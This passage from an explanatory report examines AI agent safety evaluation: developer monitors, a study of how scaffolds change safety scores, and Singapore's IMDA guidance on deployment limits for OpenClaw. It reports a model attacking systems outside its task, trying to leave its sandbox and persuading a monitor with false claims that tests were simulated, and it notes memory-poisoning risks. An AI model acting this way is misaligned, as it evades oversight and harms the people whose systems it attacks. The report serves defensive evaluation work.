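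OpenAI gives fewer numbers. It says its production systems would have flagged the models' high-risk work on ExploitGym as unsafe. This is plausible, but it provides little evidence about whether those systems could recognise when an agent leaves its task. Codex's auto-review mode, which has another model check actions that need extra permissions, is more relevant. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested or how often auto-review flags harmless work.

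Both companies were judging their own products. The outside investigation at OpenAI doesn't solve this problem, because OpenAI says the investigation is about the models' alignment.

Mythos 5's repeated claim that everything was simulated had persuaded Anthropic's offline monitor. This is one of the less flattering results, and it has independent support. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined AISI's own incident using simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The model's invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, and the paper reports similar results in models from other companies. AISI has its own reputation to protect in this case, but it doesn't sell the model.

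Järviniemi and colleagues also advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the model wrote that the test wasn't real. An unrestricted test can therefore reveal a tendency worth looking for in the released product, though it can't show how often the product will behave that way.

Anthropic believes the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its experiments give some reason to doubt this, because Mythos 5 often tried to leave its sandbox in simulated tasks unrelated to hacking. But those tasks were impossible to complete without leaving the sandbox, so Mythos 5 would presumably try to leave much less often in ordinary use.

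### How much does the scaffold change a safety score?

Developers could test a model once and rely on the result in many products if safety scores stayed the same in every scaffold. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, first posted in March 2026 and revised in October, David Gringras gave six models the same questions in four configurations. The models answered directly, in a simple ReAct loop, with a second copy of the model criticising the first answer, or by map-reduce. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers.

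The questions tested for social bias, common false beliefs, agreeing with whatever the user thinks, and refusing the wrong requests. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112, leaving out, among others, empty responses and some from the wrong model.

Models that answered directly were safe 75.9% of the time by these measures. ReAct and the critic each lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, which is small enough to ignore for most purposes. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

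Much of that drop may come from missing answer options. Most questions were multiple choice, and when map-reduce split them up, the separate parts usually lost the options. Gringras restored the options for five models. Four recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing.

In a separate experiment with 4,400 answers, Gringras gave five models the same questions with and without answer options:

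| What the questions test | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting the user's opinion | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Avoiding common false beliefs | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |

Changing the question format changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, more than ReAct or the critic did. These gaps may partly reflect differences in marking, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended answers. The scores therefore don't establish that removing the options makes models safer.

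The averages also hide large differences between models. Map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score for resisting the user's opinion by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average across all the models hardly changed. A company that relied on the average would have misjudged both models. Gringras concludes that developers have to test each configuration separately, and this result strongly supports that conclusion.

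The finding that two scaffolds made little difference is easier to misuse. The ReAct agent had a calculator, a notepad and a way to search the question, but no email, files or internet, so it had no folder to delete and nobody to deceive. The benchmarks also leave out hacking, dangerous biology and deliberate deception. In ClawsBench, where agents could act on imitation email accounts, adding skills to one scaffold raised its rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 48%. (Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Without that model, the map-reduce drop shrinks to 5.6 points but doesn't disappear.)

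### A deployment envelope for OpenClaw

IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw, describes in detail what a deployment envelope could contain. It begins by advising businesses against running the open-source version in critical systems or on sensitive data, and individuals against using it for financial transactions or sensitive personal information. Brandon Wang's agent, which could log into a bank account, would be well outside these limits.

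The rest of the advice is easier to follow with a modest job in mind, such as answering emails about the library's opening hours:

| Part of the envelope | IMDA's advice | At the library |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | A dedicated device or separate cloud machine, since a basic container may not isolate the agent well enough | A spare computer without the membership list |
| Accounts | Accounts made for the agent, with the least access that works | A mailbox used only for general questions |
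| Passwords | A separate service inserts them, so the agent never sees them | The agent can use the mailbox but can't reveal its password |
| Network | A proxy controls which outside services the agent can contact | Only the model, the mailbox and the library's website |
| Approvals | A person approves payments, deletions of critical data and messages sent for the organisation | The librarian approves each reply |
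| Logs | A lasting record of every action, which the agent can't alter | The librarian can see every draft, including the rejected ones |

IMDA wants software to enforce the approvals where possible, because an agent can forget or get around an instruction in its prompt. The off switch, the network controls and the logging should also be out of the agent's reach. Before relying on these controls, the librarian should try to break them, for example by asking the agent for a file it shouldn't be able to read, or by refusing an approval to see whether the agent stops.

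Approving every reply about opening hours may be too much work, so the librarian might let the agent send one standard reply without approval and check everything else. The guidance leaves that judgement to the user. Some exposure remains even within these limits, because the text of each email still goes to the company that runs the model.

IMDA bases its advice on its governance framework and on the experience of government agencies and companies that have tried OpenClaw. It doesn't measure how much harm each precaution prevents. A library that follows all the advice has sensible limits, but still needs its own tests to know how well they work.

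### Why an old approval expires

Suppose the librarian later lets the agent see the membership list so that it can also tell people when their books are due. The model and scaffold are the same, and the earlier tests were sound. But a stranger's email might now get the agent to disclose a member's address, which was impossible when the librarian ran those tests.

A safeguard that worked with one model can fail with a new one. The same auto mode refused 66% of what Mythos 5 did in one incident and 7% of what the research model did in another. The incidents also differed, so the gap isn't due to the models alone, but nobody could have predicted the second figure from the first. Gringras's results suggest that changing the scaffold carries a similar risk.

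OpenClaw's scaffold changes every day or two. According to IMDA, its developers released more than 100 updates between November and 27 April 2026. IMDA urges users to install updates promptly because they fix security flaws, but each one also changes the software the user tested. A small library can't repeat a full evaluation that often, but it can at least repeat the attempts at forbidden actions, which take minutes.

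The agent's memory can change without an update. IMDA warns that an attacker could plant several harmless-looking notes over time that together lead the agent to send data out. If the agent starts behaving strangely, IMDA therefore recommends rebuilding its machine from a clean copy, and notes that the stored memory may need restoring too.

### A high score and a clean record

GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 of its runs. The same model would have no way to attack a network while correcting spelling in a business's document if it received only the document, could use no tools and returned only text. The high score is a good reason to ask for strong restrictions, and for evidence that they work, before giving the model a shell and an internet connection, but it isn't evidence that those restrictions fail.

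The opposite mistake is to treat a model as harmless because it has caused no trouble in a restricted product. Suppose a model attacks systems outside its task in 50% of runs with a plain prompt but in 0.4% of runs in a product, similar to the drop OpenAI saw with Codex's scaffold and instructions. A customer who ran the product 100 times on the same tasks would have a 67% chance of seeing no attacks. That record would be accurate, but it would be almost no evidence of how the same model behaves with a plain prompt.

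A record is more informative if it includes what the restrictions prevented. Suppose the library's agent drafts 2,000 replies in a year, the librarian reviews each one before it is sent, and no reader receives a harmful reply. The librarian now wants to let the agent send replies itself. If the log includes 12 drafts that the librarian rejected because they would have caused harm, the agent made a serious mistake in about one of every 167 replies, and readers should expect roughly the same rate once nobody is checking.
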